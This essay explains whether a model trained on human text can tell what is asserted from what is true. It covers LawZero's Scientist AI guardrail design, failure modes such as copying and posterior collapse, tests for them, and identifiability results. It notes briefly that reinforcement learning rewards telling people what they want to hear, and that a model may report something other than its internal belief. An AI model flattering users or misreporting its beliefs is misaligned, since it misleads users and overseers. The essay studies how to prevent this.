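# Whether a model trained on human text can confuse what is asserted with what is true

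## Truth and assertion as separate variables in a learned world model

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Nearly everything it learns about the world comes from what people wrote, and people write false things by mistake, to persuade, as a joke, or because everyone around them believes the same. Some researchers have therefore proposed AI systems that would treat a written claim only as evidence and estimate separately whether it is true. A single network then has to distinguish whether someone asserted a claim from whether the claim is true. The two go together in most text, so a network might come to use one in place of the other.

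### What a text predictor estimates

The first stage of training a language model is a guessing exercise. The network receives the text so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Over trillions of tokens this drives the network toward

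P(next token | text so far),

which is a fact about texts. If the text so far comes from a flat-Earth forum, "flat" is a good continuation of "The Earth is", and a model that gives it a high probability has made no mistake.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 to build a system that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030". The system would return the probability of rain, 0.05 in this case. A language model also assigns numbers to the sentence, but they measure how likely the words are to follow one another.

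Developers then train the model in a second stage, reinforcement learning, which makes well-scored behaviour more frequent. Some scores come from problems with checkable answers, where being correct raises the score. Others come from human approval, and Bengio observes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that text telling people what they want to hear often scores better than true text.

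Language models may still represent what is true. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the host Rob Wiblin objected that current models do not call the Earth flat just because many people do. Bengio granted the point for conspiracy theories but said that models reproduce errors most people share, such as the biases behind discrimination. He also agreed that models probably represent the truth internally, since knowing the facts helps them predict text. His complaint is that this knowledge is hard to access, because a model answers questions as some persona would, and no label in the training data marks which internal quantity is the belief. Paul Christiano and collaborators posed this problem in 2021 under the name "eliciting latent knowledge".

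### Inferring a truth from an assertion

Probability theory has a standard way to separate whether a claim is true from whether a source asserted it. For a claim x and one source, the assertion variable A equals 1 if the source said x and 0 if it did not, which anyone can check by looking at the text. The truth variable T, which nobody observes, equals 1 if x is true and 0 otherwise.

A variable of this kind is a latent variable: the model never sees it, and infers it because it helps to explain what the model does see. In one line, the model explains the assertion by summing over both possible states of the truth:

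P(A) = P(T=1) · P(A | T=1) + P(T=0) · P(A | T=0).

The prior is the probability of the latent variable before the evidence comes in. Let the claim be a somewhat unlikely one:

P(T=1) = 0.30.

The likelihood states how probable the evidence is under each state of the latent variable. Let the source be talkative and only loosely reliable, so that it usually asserts x if x is true and fairly often asserts x anyway:

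P(A=1 | T=1) = 0.8 and P(A=1 | T=0) = 0.4.

Multiplying prior by likelihood gives the probability of each combination.

| | Source asserts x (A=1) | Source does not (A=0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x is true (T=1) | 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.30 |
| x is false (T=0) | 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

The posterior is the probability of the latent variable once the evidence is in. Bayes' rule obtains it by keeping only the column that matches the observation and asking what share of it belongs to T=1:

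P(T=1 | A=1) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 0.46.

The assertion raises the probability of x by 16 points, but x is still more likely false than true. If the source had not asserted x, the same rule would have given x a probability of 0.06 / 0.48 = 0.125.

A pure text predictor, asked about this source, should answer 0.52, the probability that the source asserts x. The probability that x is true is 0.30 before the source asserts it and 0.46 afterwards. A system that confused assertion with truth and gave 0.52 instead of 0.46 would be off by only six points, an error that would be hard to notice from outside.

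When several sources assert x, the posterior depends on whether they are independent. Suppose a second source has the same habits as the first and also asserts x. If the two are independent given whether x is true, the posterior rises to 0.192 / 0.304, about 0.63, and ten such sources would take it above 0.99. If the other nine copy the first, the posterior stays at 0.46. A system that weighs testimony properly therefore needs a world model, a learned probabilistic account of how facts, sources and texts depend on one another. Bengio told 80,000 Hours how such a system should treat the claim that the Earth is flat. Many people assert it, but given everything else in the data, the better explanation is that they form a group with a shared false belief.

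### Why a network has to approximate the answer

The table above has four cells. A world model covers an enormous number of claims, and the claims bear on one another: whether a drug works bears on whether a trial was honest, which bears on whether its authors are reliable elsewhere. To get the posterior of one claim exactly, the calculation has to sum over every combination of truth values for the rest. With K claims and a body of data D,

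P(T₁=1 | D) = Σ P(T₁=1, t₂, …, t_K | D), with 2^(K−1) terms in the sum.

Exact inference over 300 claims involves about 10⁹⁰ terms, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Shortcuts exist when the claims depend on one another in a simple pattern, such as a chain, but nobody expects such a pattern in ordinary text, which is why exact inference is called intractable.

One way out is to run a fresh approximate calculation for every query, for instance by sampling many combinations of truth values and counting. That is slow. Amortized inference pays the cost once, in training. A single network, the inference network, learns to map any evidence directly to an approximate posterior:

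Q(T=1 | A=a) ≈ P(T=1 | A=a) for every a, with one fixed set of weights.

In the running example, a perfect inference network would output 0.46 for A=1 and 0.125 for A=0. In a real system, most queries would not appear in the training data, so the network would have to generalize. Its output would still have the form of a posterior, but it would be a guess whose accuracy depends on how well the network was trained. The assertion is given in the network's input, but the truth has to be inferred. If the network learns a simpler computation instead of that inference, the truth variable can stop carrying information of its own, a failure called collapse.

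### The Scientist AI design

The question matters in practice because LawZero means to build such a system, which it calls Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a system without goals of its own, made of a world model that generates theories to explain the data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. It is meant to explain human behaviour instead of imitating it. Its first use would be as a guardrail that estimates, before an AI agent acts, the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. This estimate must be the probability of harm itself, and the probability that people would call the action harmless can't replace it, especially for a new kind of action that nobody has written about.

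The mathematical version came in 2026, when Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the system as a list of definitions and requirements. They begin with statements, sentences that describe a determinate property of the world, and give each one a variable that is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" qualifies. "Hello!" does not, though "Yoshua uttered Hello!" does. The system starts from a broad prior P₀ that favours theories with short descriptions, and its target is the posterior after a data set Dₙ of n records:

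Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

the probability that statement y is true given context x and all the data.

In an ordinary latent-variable model, the latent variables have no labels, and someone has to work out afterwards what each one represents. Here a sentence names every variable, observed or latent, so a user can ask about a latent variable in English. Bengio and colleagues rely on the compositional structure of language to extend meaning to sentences that never occurred in training. They regard this as a partial answer to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since a network might also encode beliefs that no sentence expresses.

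Before training, a processing step called contextualization rewrites the same text that language models learn from, so that the wording marks each record as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a program, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named agent said something, along with the source, venue and time. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a record stating that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record is true because the FAQ made that claim, whether or not the Earth is accelerating upward.

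Rewriting each claim as a communication act, a record that someone made the claim, turns a data set full of false claims into one of true statements. A Bayesian needs true statements because conditioning on a false one corrupts every inference that depends on it. Bengio (2025) called this step a "truthification pipeline" in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk from the previous November. By default, the pipeline doesn't assume that a claim is true, so it rewrites claims in scientific papers the same way it rewrites tweets.

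Factual syntax, the form of words reserved for statements about the world, also expresses hypotheses whose truth nobody has observed. "The Earth is flat" in factual syntax is a latent variable whose posterior should be close to zero, while "The Flat Earth Society stated that the Earth is flat" is a communication act with a probability close to one. A user who wants the system's estimate of the world asks in factual syntax. The design therefore needs some verified facts. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that their main purpose is to teach the network what statements about the world look like, so that the same syntax will work for questions about politics or psychology, where hardly any verified records exist.

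The border between the two kinds of record is less sharp than the definition suggests. Bengio and colleagues list "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of factual syntax, and LawZero lists the statement that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer. Both are true, but they are conclusions that scientists drew from many measurements, rather than measurements, program outputs or proofs themselves. Somebody has to decide which conclusions are safe enough to enter as facts. In the interview, Wiblin sketched a quick first version in which language models would pick out the verified facts, limited at the start to things that 99.9% of people would agree with. Bengio replied that this was exactly the plan, though he may have been agreeing only with the general idea of a rough prototype. Taken literally, the plan would choose the examples of factual syntax by how many people agree with them, and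 a network could then learn that "factual" means "widely agreed". The definition in the formal paper is stricter, and it matters that an implementation keeps to it.

The Predictor, written Q, is the inference network. It takes a query (x, y) and returns a number Q(y | x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of Pₙ(y | x). It keeps no memory between queries. Bengio and colleagues require the training objective to have the exact posterior, Pₙ, as its unique minimum, but they do not commit to a particular loss function.

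The Predictor can answer a query in one pass, which is fast but may be incoherent, or it can use a second network, the Explainer. The Explainer proposes a small set of latent statements that might bear on the answer. The Predictor estimates the probability of each one, and the system samples truth values from those probabilities and averages the resulting predictions over many draws. Bengio and colleagues compare the latent statements to a proof sketch, which makes it easier to judge whether a conjecture follows from some axioms. The Explainer saves computation by selecting a few latent statements, since averaging over all of them is infeasible, but it does not determine whether they are true.

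In the running example, suppose the query is whether the source will assert x. The Explainer proposes the latent statement "x is true". The Predictor gives this statement probability 0.30, so about 300 of 1,000 draws set it to true. It assigns probability 0.8 to an assertion in those draws and 0.4 in the other 700. The average is (300 × 0.8 + 700 × 0.4) / 1,000 = 0.52, the same number as before, but the system now calculates it from an estimate of whether x is true.

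Whenever a query involves a communication act that asserts x, Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer's latent statements to include "x is true" (Requirement 4.6). These statements can also cover other explanations, such as the speaker's motives or the group the speaker belongs to. Without this requirement, the Explainer could explain the assertion by the speaker's habits or the fashion of the day and ignore whether x is true.

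Requirement 4.6 is meant to create a training signal where there would otherwise be none. On most subjects that people care about, the data contain only communication acts, so without the requirement the network would never practise factual syntax there. With it, every recorded assertion provides practice, because the Predictor has to put a probability on "x is true" and then use it to predict the assertion. If the source did assert x, the draws with x true predicted this better than the draws with x false, and the resulting weight update also adjusts the estimate for "x is true". The network therefore has to commit, as Bengio puts it, to a probability for the claim, without ever having to accept the claim as true.

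The rule ensures that a variable with the right name exists and takes part in the prediction, but it cannot ensure what the variable means. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning must be determined by the broader pattern of evidence, "not by surface wording alone". They argue that the pattern will suffice, chiefly because facts about the world explain many texts at once, and they class this as an assumption to test. When a listener asked Bengio which part of the programme might prove hardest, he said that the meaning of a latent variable might drift into something else. He had arguments that it should not, but could not completely rule this out. He suggested tests that compare what the latent variables mean with how an ordinary language model interprets the same words.

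### What exists so far

Scientist AI is a specification. Bengio and colleagues give only the conditions that contextualization must meet and say that they provide no completed algorithm. They report no experiments and list empirical tests of contextualization and of the paper's assumptions about meaning as future work. The paper's claims about accuracy hold in the limit of enough data and computation. LawZero's announcement of 2 July 2026, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, also presented the paper as a mathematical framework.

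LawZero does not appear to have published an implementation or any experimental results since then. LawZero (2026) announced on 16 September that Canada and Germany would provide up to CAD $300 million to develop the system. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian magazine article from 10 November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, before the formal paper came out, Bengio described two kinds of experiment. One would train small models, with fewer than 10 billion weights, from scratch on contextualized data and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same text. The other would continue training an existing language model with the new objective and data format. For a large model, this takes far less compute, but the mathematical guarantees no longer apply because they assume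 a network trained from scratch. It would also start with a network whose entire previous training had taught it what people say.

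## Three ways the truth variable can fail

A network that has mostly learned what people say can get the truth variable wrong in several ways, each of which gives different probabilities. In the running example (prior 0.30, likelihoods 0.8 and 0.4), the correct probability that the claim is true after one assertion is 0.46.

### Copying, consensus substitution and disuse

Copying means that the network reports x as true because someone asserted x. Its output follows the assertion variable,

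Q(T=1 | A=a) = a,

so it returns 1.00 after the assertion. The source's reliability makes no difference, and neither does the prior.

In consensus substitution, the truth variable comes to mean "people would say x". It still responds to evidence, but its output is the probability that another source with the same habits would assert x. Writing A′ for that second source's assertion,

Q(T=1 | A=a) = P(A′=1 | A=a).

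After the first source asserts x, this is 0.46 × 0.8 + 0.54 × 0.4 ≈ 0.58. The literature on eliciting latent knowledge describes a closely related case, the "human simulator", which answers as a human observer would.

Disuse means that the network ignores the truth variable, whose posterior stays at the prior:

Q(T=1 | A=a) = P(T=1) = 0.30 for every a.

Researchers who work on latent-variable models call this posterior collapse.

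| Evidence | Right answer | Copying | Consensus substitution | Disuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source asserts x | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| One source does not assert x | 0.125 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Ten independent sources assert x | 0.998 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| One source asserts x, but a conclusive measurement shows that x is false | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

A single number is not enough to diagnose the failure, because a real network could fail partially. One that moved 23% of the way from the right answer toward copying would return 0.58 after an assertion, as consensus substitution does. But when the source does not assert x, the partial copier returns about 0.10 and consensus substitution returns 0.45.

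Consensus substitution can even produce the right probability. Suppose the variable means "most people would say x", and the population is large and asserts claims at the same rates as the source. Then 80% assert x if it is true and 40% if it is false, so a majority asserts x exactly when x is true. The probability of "most people would say x" is therefore 0.46, the same as the probability of x. The variable has the wrong meaning, but nobody could detect this until the model was given a claim that the majority gets wrong.

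### Where the failure sits

A wrong answer can come from the exact posterior, from the inference network or from the optimization, and each calls for a different repair.

First, the exact posterior can fail to depend on what the source asserts. Suppose the world model assigns probability 0.52 to the source asserting x, whether or not x is true. This model predicts a single assertion exactly as well as the original model, which also gave the assertion probability 0.52 overall. But the assertion is no longer evidence about x, so Bayes' rule returns the prior, 0.30, however much computation is used. Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, proved that the posterior equals the prior if and only if the likelihood of the data does not depend on the latent variable. They add that an approximation cannot "uncollapse" a posterior that has collapsed.

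For Scientist AI, this failure would occur if the prior or the class of theories made the wrong reading the best one. More training would then make things worse by bringing the network closer to the resulting posterior. The safety theorem of Bengio and colleagues would not reveal the problem, because it measures the danger of a deployed Predictor under the same posterior. They acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards.

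Bengio and colleagues also argue that isolated misreadings are tolerable, because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors, and few possible networks would make them. They grant that a systematic misreading aligned with a harm would be dangerous, but expect it to be rare. Consensus substitution fits this argument poorly, because a single misreading would produce errors on every question where general opinion is wrong, with no further coordination needed.

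If the exact posterior is 0.46 and the inference network cannot reproduce it, the failure is in the network. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, divide this kind of error into an approximation gap and an amortization gap. The approximation gap occurs because the permitted family of distributions does not contain the true posterior. The amortization gap occurs because a single network handles every input and does not find the best permitted distribution for each. In their models of handwritten digits, the two gaps were about equal, at 1.43 and 1.34 nats (a unit of information). In a model of small colour photographs, the amortization gap made up 37.47 of the 52.22 nats of error, so it may matter more as data become harder to model.

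For a single yes-or-no claim, any probability between 0 and 1 is available, so there is no approximation gap and the whole error is an amortization gap. In the running example, this gap is 0.77 nats for copying, 0.05 for disuse and 0.03 for consensus substitution.

Finally, training may fail to reach the right answer even though the network can represent it. Dai, Wang and Wipf (2019) proved in *The Usual Suspects?* that this can happen in a variational autoencoder, a common latent-variable model. If the part that generates the data is even slightly nonlinear, some data sets have both a best solution that reconstructs them perfectly and a bad local minimum where the posterior equals the prior. Training can get stuck there because no small change to the weights improves the result. The objective is sound in this case, so a better starting point or training schedule could help.

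An experimenter could separate the three causes in a small artificial world. Ten claims have only 1,024 combinations of truth values, so a computer can calculate the exact posterior. If that posterior is wrong, the world model is at fault. If it is right but the network's answer is wrong, the experimenter can look for better weights for the same network, for example by training it directly on the exact answers. If the search finds them, the original optimization was at fault. Otherwise, the network may lack the capacity, but this is less conclusive because the search might have missed better weights.

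### What can look like collapse

A network that nearly always agrees with a source may be right to do so. If a source asserts x with probability 0.99 when x is true and 0.01 when x is false, one assertion raises the probability of x from 0.30 to 0.98. A network that merely copied the source would give almost the same probability. The two networks differ when a less reliable source makes the same claim, because only justified trust falls with the source's reliability.

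An honest estimate can also be badly wrong. If ten sources assert x, but nine copied the first and nothing in the data reveals the copying, a sound system would be nearly certain of x, and x might be false. Bengio and colleagues allow for this, since they use "honest" to mean faithful to the posterior, which can be mistaken when data are scarce or the model class is wrong. The right test for collapse is therefore to compare the system's estimate with the posterior on the same evidence. Scoring how often the system's confident answers are true would not separate collapse from honest errors like the one above.

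A model that has the right estimate but reports something else is also not a case of collapse. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had language models play historical figures such as Darwin. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads from a network's internal activity whether the network treats a statement as true. They tested it on false statements that the figure would have believed, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves.

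After fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers per figure, a 70-billion-parameter model claimed the figure's identity in 98% of its answers to questions about who it was. But on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the figure's outdated beliefs rose by only 0.05, and the model defended them only 14% of the time when challenged. A more thorough form of character training raised the score by 0.12, and the model then defended the beliefs 62% of the time, so training can change more than what the model says.

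The probe may not measure truth itself, however. The outdated beliefs scored 0.43 after the fine-tuning on in-character answers, which had added only 0.05, so they presumably scored well above ordinary falsehoods from the start. A variable that partly tracked what people have said would produce this pattern, but so would one that tracked plausibility. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may pick up coherence or how likely a statement is to appear in text. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise concludes that such probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective truth.

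A plain text predictor may have no general truth variable. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, trained a small network on 10,000 artificial encyclopedia articles written by three types of author. The first type believed one set of propositions, the second believed another, and the third believed both, even where they contradicted each other. The articles weren't labeled by author type, but a simple classifier could identify the type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. The network had learned which type of author believes what, but nothing in its data or task required it to represent which beliefs were true.

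### Hard cases

The flat-Earth FAQ from the previous section is the standard illustration, but it tests only for copying. A copying network would treat the FAQ's claim as true, while a network with consensus substitution would treat it as false because most people reject it. A system could therefore handle every flat-Earth text correctly and still be tracking general opinion rather than truth.

When Arthur Conan Doyle wrote that Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street, he was writing fiction, not claiming it was true. The assertion variable should therefore be 0, and the record should state only that the story contains the sentence. If contextualization wrongly marked the sentence as a claim, the probability should still stay at the prior, since a novelist would write it whether or not such a man existed. Disuse would also leave the probability at the prior, but that is a failure only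 when the evidence is informative. Consensus substitution would give the wrong probability, because people asked where Holmes lived will say Baker Street.

Some sentences have no truth value, so a yes-or-no variable cannot represent them. Bengio and colleagues treat statements of taste and contested moral claims as communication acts only, just as they treat "Hello!", without deciding whether moral claims can be true. Current language models seem to make a similar distinction internally. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) examines 16 open-source models and reports a separate signal for statements that are neither true nor false.

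The scientific consensus on what causes peptic ulcers, sores in the lining of the stomach or upper gut, turned out to be wrong. According to the Nobel Assembly (2005), doctors considered stress and lifestyle the major causes in 1982, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren discovered the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. It causes more than 90% of duodenal ulcers and up to 80% of gastric ones. A sound system with only the earlier literature would have given "bacteria cause most ulcers" a low probability. That would have been an honest error, and consensus substitution would have produced much the same probability.

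Public and expert opinion can differ. The US CDC report *Knowledge About Causes of Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1997) describes a survey of 2,512 adults in which about 60% blamed stress and 27% a bacterial infection. In two earlier surveys, roughly 90% of physicians named the infection as the primary cause. "People would say x" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which people, and a network could track the views of the public, the experts or whoever writes the most.

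A truth variable should have started to move with Marshall and Warren's study of biopsies from 100 patients, before either group did, and then moved again with the experiments on volunteers and the trials in which antibiotics cured the disease. Scientist AI would receive most of this evidence as testimony, in scientific papers. Bengio and colleagues want the system to judge a theory by how well it fits directly observed evidence, without having to accept the current consensus.

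Undisputed claims that people often write down are almost useless for diagnosis. A sound system, a copying network and a network that substitutes consensus for truth would all give "Paris is the capital of France" a probability near one. Undisputed claims that nobody bothers to write down are more useful. Probably no text states that Jane Austen had a spleen, so a copying network would give that claim a probability near zero. A sound system would give it a probability near one, because people would leave it unsaid whether or not it was true, so their silence isn't evidence against it. A network that substitutes consensus for truth would also pass this test, since anyone would agree with the claim if asked.

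Truth and consensus can differ even when a claim is about public opinion. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, surveyed 6,119 Americans and compared their guesses about public opinion with national polls. About 66% of Americans were worried about climate change, but most believed that fewer than half were, so most would have denied the true statement "Most Americans are worried about climate change."

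A fixed correction would not repair the consensus reading, because people overestimate agreement in some places and underestimate it in others. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, an 11-country study, people estimated how many of their compatriots think climate change is mainly human-caused. Estimates in Brazil were 12 percentage points too low, and those in China were 17 points too high.

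### Tests for the three failures

Bengio and colleagues propose four kinds of stress test to check whether factual syntax has the meaning it should. The tests do not work equally well on all three forms of collapse.

| Test | Copying | Consensus substitution | Disuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs in the two syntaxes | Caught | Caught only if one sentence is about general opinion | Missed |
| Paraphrase and translation | Caught if it depends on wording | Mostly missed | Missed |
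| Contradiction and entailment | Caught when sources contradict each other | Missed if opinion is consistent | Missed |
| Domains seen almost only as testimony | Caught, given independent answers | Caught where opinion is wrong | Caught, given independent answers |

A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one respect, here "x" and "the source stated x". A system with the copying failure gives both a probability near one. A system with the disuse failure passes this test because it gives them clearly different probabilities, 0.30 and 1.00. Detecting consensus substitution requires changing the second sentence to "another source would state x". A sound system then gives 0.46 and 0.58, while a system that has merged the two gives 0.58 for both. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) tests language models on the KaBLE benchmark, which already has tasks of this general kind. The benchmark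 includes direct questions of fact and questions about what someone asserts, believes or knows, in true and false versions.

Paraphrase and translation tests check whether a network gives the same answer when a query is reworded or translated. They would expose a network that accepts a claim only when the query repeats the source's own words, but not one that copies the source's meaning. They would also miss a network that substitutes consensus for truth, unless it uses the consensus among speakers of the query's language. In that case, it would assign different probabilities in French and Japanese to a claim on which French and Japanese speakers disagree.

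Contradiction tests detect copying, because if one source asserts x and another denies it, the network accepts both, and the probabilities add up to 2. Disuse passes with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.70, which add up to 1. Consensus substitution can also pass, because if each person's opinions are consistent, the shares of people who would accept each claim obey the laws of probability. Experiments with probes suggest that this is a problem in practice. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports that in capable models, probes trained on simple statements generalize well to logical transformations of them. These same probes probably mix truth with accepted belief. A failed test can also mislead. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that models do not encode truth and falsehood symmetrically, so a network might mishandle negation for reasons unrelated to testimony.

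The most demanding of the four tests uses domains that appear in the training data almost only as testimony. It needs an answer key, which such domains usually lack. Researchers could create one by taking a field with good measurements, removing those measurements from the training data while leaving what people said about the field, and scoring the network against the measurements. Some questions have to cover points on which people were wrong, or a network that substitutes consensus for truth will score well.

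Bengio and colleagues also suggest inspecting the latent statements that the Explainer proposes. The design requires "x is true" to be among them, so finding it there proves little. A more informative test would be to set that statement to true, then to false, and compare the predicted probabilities of the source's assertion. In the running example, a sound world model gives 0.8 and 0.4, copying gives 1 and 0, consensus substitution gives 0.58 and 0.45, and disuse gives 0.52 both times. If the system gives 0.8 and 0.4 but its estimate for x stays at 0.30 after the assertion, its world model is sound and the fault is in the inference network or its training.

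## Why assertions alone do not settle which variable is the truth

The numbers in the running example were given. A real system would have to learn them from text, and several sets of numbers can fit the same text equally well. In that case, neither a better inference network nor more text of the same kind helps, because the right world model fits the data no better than the alternatives.

A model is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would fix its parameters or latent variables uniquely. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, write the condition as

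P_θ(data) = P_θ′(data) implies θ = θ′,

where θ and θ′ are two settings of all the model's parameters. When the condition fails, a model can match the observed data perfectly and still have the wrong prior and the wrong posterior for its latent variables.

### Swapping true and false

Imagine a large collection of claims like x. In the running example, 30% of them are true, and each source asserts 80% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. Now exchange the labels, so that 70% of the claims are true and each source asserts 40% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones. Then

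P(A=1) = 0.70 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.52,

exactly as before. Adding sources does not break the tie. With enough independent sources for every claim, the claims would fall into two groups: 30% of them, which about 80% of sources assert, and 70% of them, which about 40% of sources assert. Both settings predict these two groups. They differ only over which group contains the true claims, and no further assertion bears on that.

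After ten independent sources assert x, the probability of x is 0.998 under the original setting and 0.002 under the swapped one. Someone who started with equal confidence in the two settings would give x a probability of 0.50 after one assertion and the same after ten.

We could choose which variable to call the truth by assuming that people assert true claims more often than false ones. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) uses a similar assumption in a proof about yes-or-no latent variables. It requires an observation to become more likely when all the latent variables behind it are switched on. The assumption about people seems reasonable for most claims, but nobody could learn it from the assertions themselves, and it sometimes fails. A manufacturer may declare a product safe more often when it is dangerous than when it is safe. For popular misconceptions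 as a class, the assumption labels the wrong group "true".

### What disagreement rules out

Text from a single source would not even rule out copying. In a world model where 52% of claims are true and the source asserts exactly those, the chance that it asserts x is also 0.52, and copying is the correct inference.

A second source can help distinguish between world models that fit one source's assertions equally well. If a claim's truth fully determined what people assert about it, two sources would never disagree. In the running example, both sources assert x with probability 0.304 and neither does with probability 0.264, so they agree only about 57% of the time. The table compares several of these models.

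| World model | One source asserts x | Two sources agree | A third asserts x after two have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.30, 0.8, 0.4) | 0.52 | 57% | 0.65 |
| Swapped (0.70, 0.4, 0.8) | 0.52 | 57% | 0.65 |
| Assertion equals truth | 0.52 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Truth has no effect on assertion | 0.52 | 50% | 0.52 |
| The first source is infallible | 0.52 | 57% | 0.58 |
| The latent variable is "x is in the textbooks" | 0.52 | 57% | 0.65 |

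A single disagreement between sources refutes the model in which assertion equals truth. Allowing for occasional errors does not fix this model, because two sources that were each right 99% of the time would agree on 98% of claims, which is more often than real sources agree. The model in which truth has no effect, which leads to disuse, predicts too little agreement. Under that model, two sources would assert claims independently of everything else and agree only 50% of the time, which is less often than real sources agree.

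Two sources cannot rule out a subtler version of copying, in which x is true exactly when one favoured source, perhaps an encyclopedia, asserts it, and the second source is merely unreliable. With the right error rates, this model fits both sources perfectly. A third source can rule it out. In the running example, the third source asserts 65% of the claims that both others assert, but only 49% of those that the favoured source asserts and the second does not. If the favoured source were infallible, both figures would be 58%, because the second source's assertions would add no information.

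So disagreement solves the problem of copying, at least in the world model. Three independent sources with the same habits are also enough to determine the three numbers in the running example, up to the swap. Statisticians have extended this result to annotators of unequal reliability.

### A shared cause without a name

The last row of the table is the difficult one. Because sources agree more often than they would by chance, something must influence all of them. The assertions show how often this shared cause is present and how strongly it raises the rate of assertion, but they don't show what it is. It could be that x is true, that x is in the textbooks, or that x suits the mood of the time, and the numbers would be the same whichever of these labels we gave the variable.

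A world model could contain both variables, with truth influencing the textbooks and the textbooks influencing what people say. Here are two such models:

- 25% of claims are true, and the textbooks contain 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones.
- 10% of claims are true, and the textbooks contain 75% of the true claims and 25% of the false ones.

In both models, the textbooks contain 30% of all claims, so if people assert 80% of the claims in the textbooks and 40% of the rest, the two models predict the same assertions from any number of sources. Even when thousands of sources leave no doubt that x is in the textbooks, x is true with probability 0.75 under the first model and 0.25 under the second. This is the form of consensus substitution that is hardest to correct, because nothing in the text would refute it.

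### The disentanglement theorem

Researchers in representation learning have studied a related problem. They hoped that a network trained only on raw data, such as photographs, would discover the separate factors behind the data, such as an object's size, colour and position. They call a representation disentangled when each of its variables follows just one factor. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from raw data alone.

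The theorem applies to two or more continuous latent variables z that are independent of each other. It shows that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which the mixed variables f(z) have exactly the same joint distribution as z, even though each mixed variable depends on every original one almost everywhere.

The proof constructs f in four steps:

1. Replace each variable by its percentile, which gives independent variables spread evenly between 0 and 1.
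2. Convert each percentile into the matching value of a standard normal distribution. The variables now form a cloud that is equally dense in all directions.
3. Rotate the cloud by an angle that mixes all the axes. Its distribution does not change, because it is round.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which brings back the original distribution.

A second model can use f(z) as its latent variables and reverse f before it generates the data. The two models produce identical data, but a representation that is disentangled for one is entangled for the other. A learning method has access only to the data, so it has to fail on at least one of them.

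Suppose truth and popularity were independent scores, each with a standard normal distribution. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two mixtures, (truth + popularity)/√2 and (truth − popularity)/√2. A model built on these mixtures would fit the data as well as one built on truth and popularity. But the first mixture gives a score of 0 both to an unpopular truth (truth +1, popularity −1) and to a popular falsehood (truth −1, popularity +1).

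The idea is older than deep learning. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for recovering independent signals from mixtures of them, such as the voices of several people recorded by several microphones. It works if the mixing is linear and the signals are not normally distributed. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence is not enough to recover the signals when the mixing can be nonlinear. Locatello and colleagues later gave an explicit construction in which every new variable mixes all the old ones.

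They also tested this in practice by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images. The random seed and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors. The second finding is more worrying for a truth variable, because a developer might train a model that had learned it correctly and be unable to tell.

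### Which premises hold for truth and assertion

The theorem does not apply directly to truth and assertion, because its premises fail in several places.

Truth is a yes-or-no variable, and nobody can rotate a yes-or-no variable by 45 degrees. What survives is a more general argument, which Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, write in one line. If f turns latent variables into data and m is any invertible relabelling, then

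f(z) = f(m⁻¹(m(z))),

so a model with latent variables m(z) and generator f∘m⁻¹ fits equally well, unless some assumption excludes it. A single yes-or-no variable has only one relabelling besides leaving it alone, which is to exchange 0 and 1. That is the label swap.

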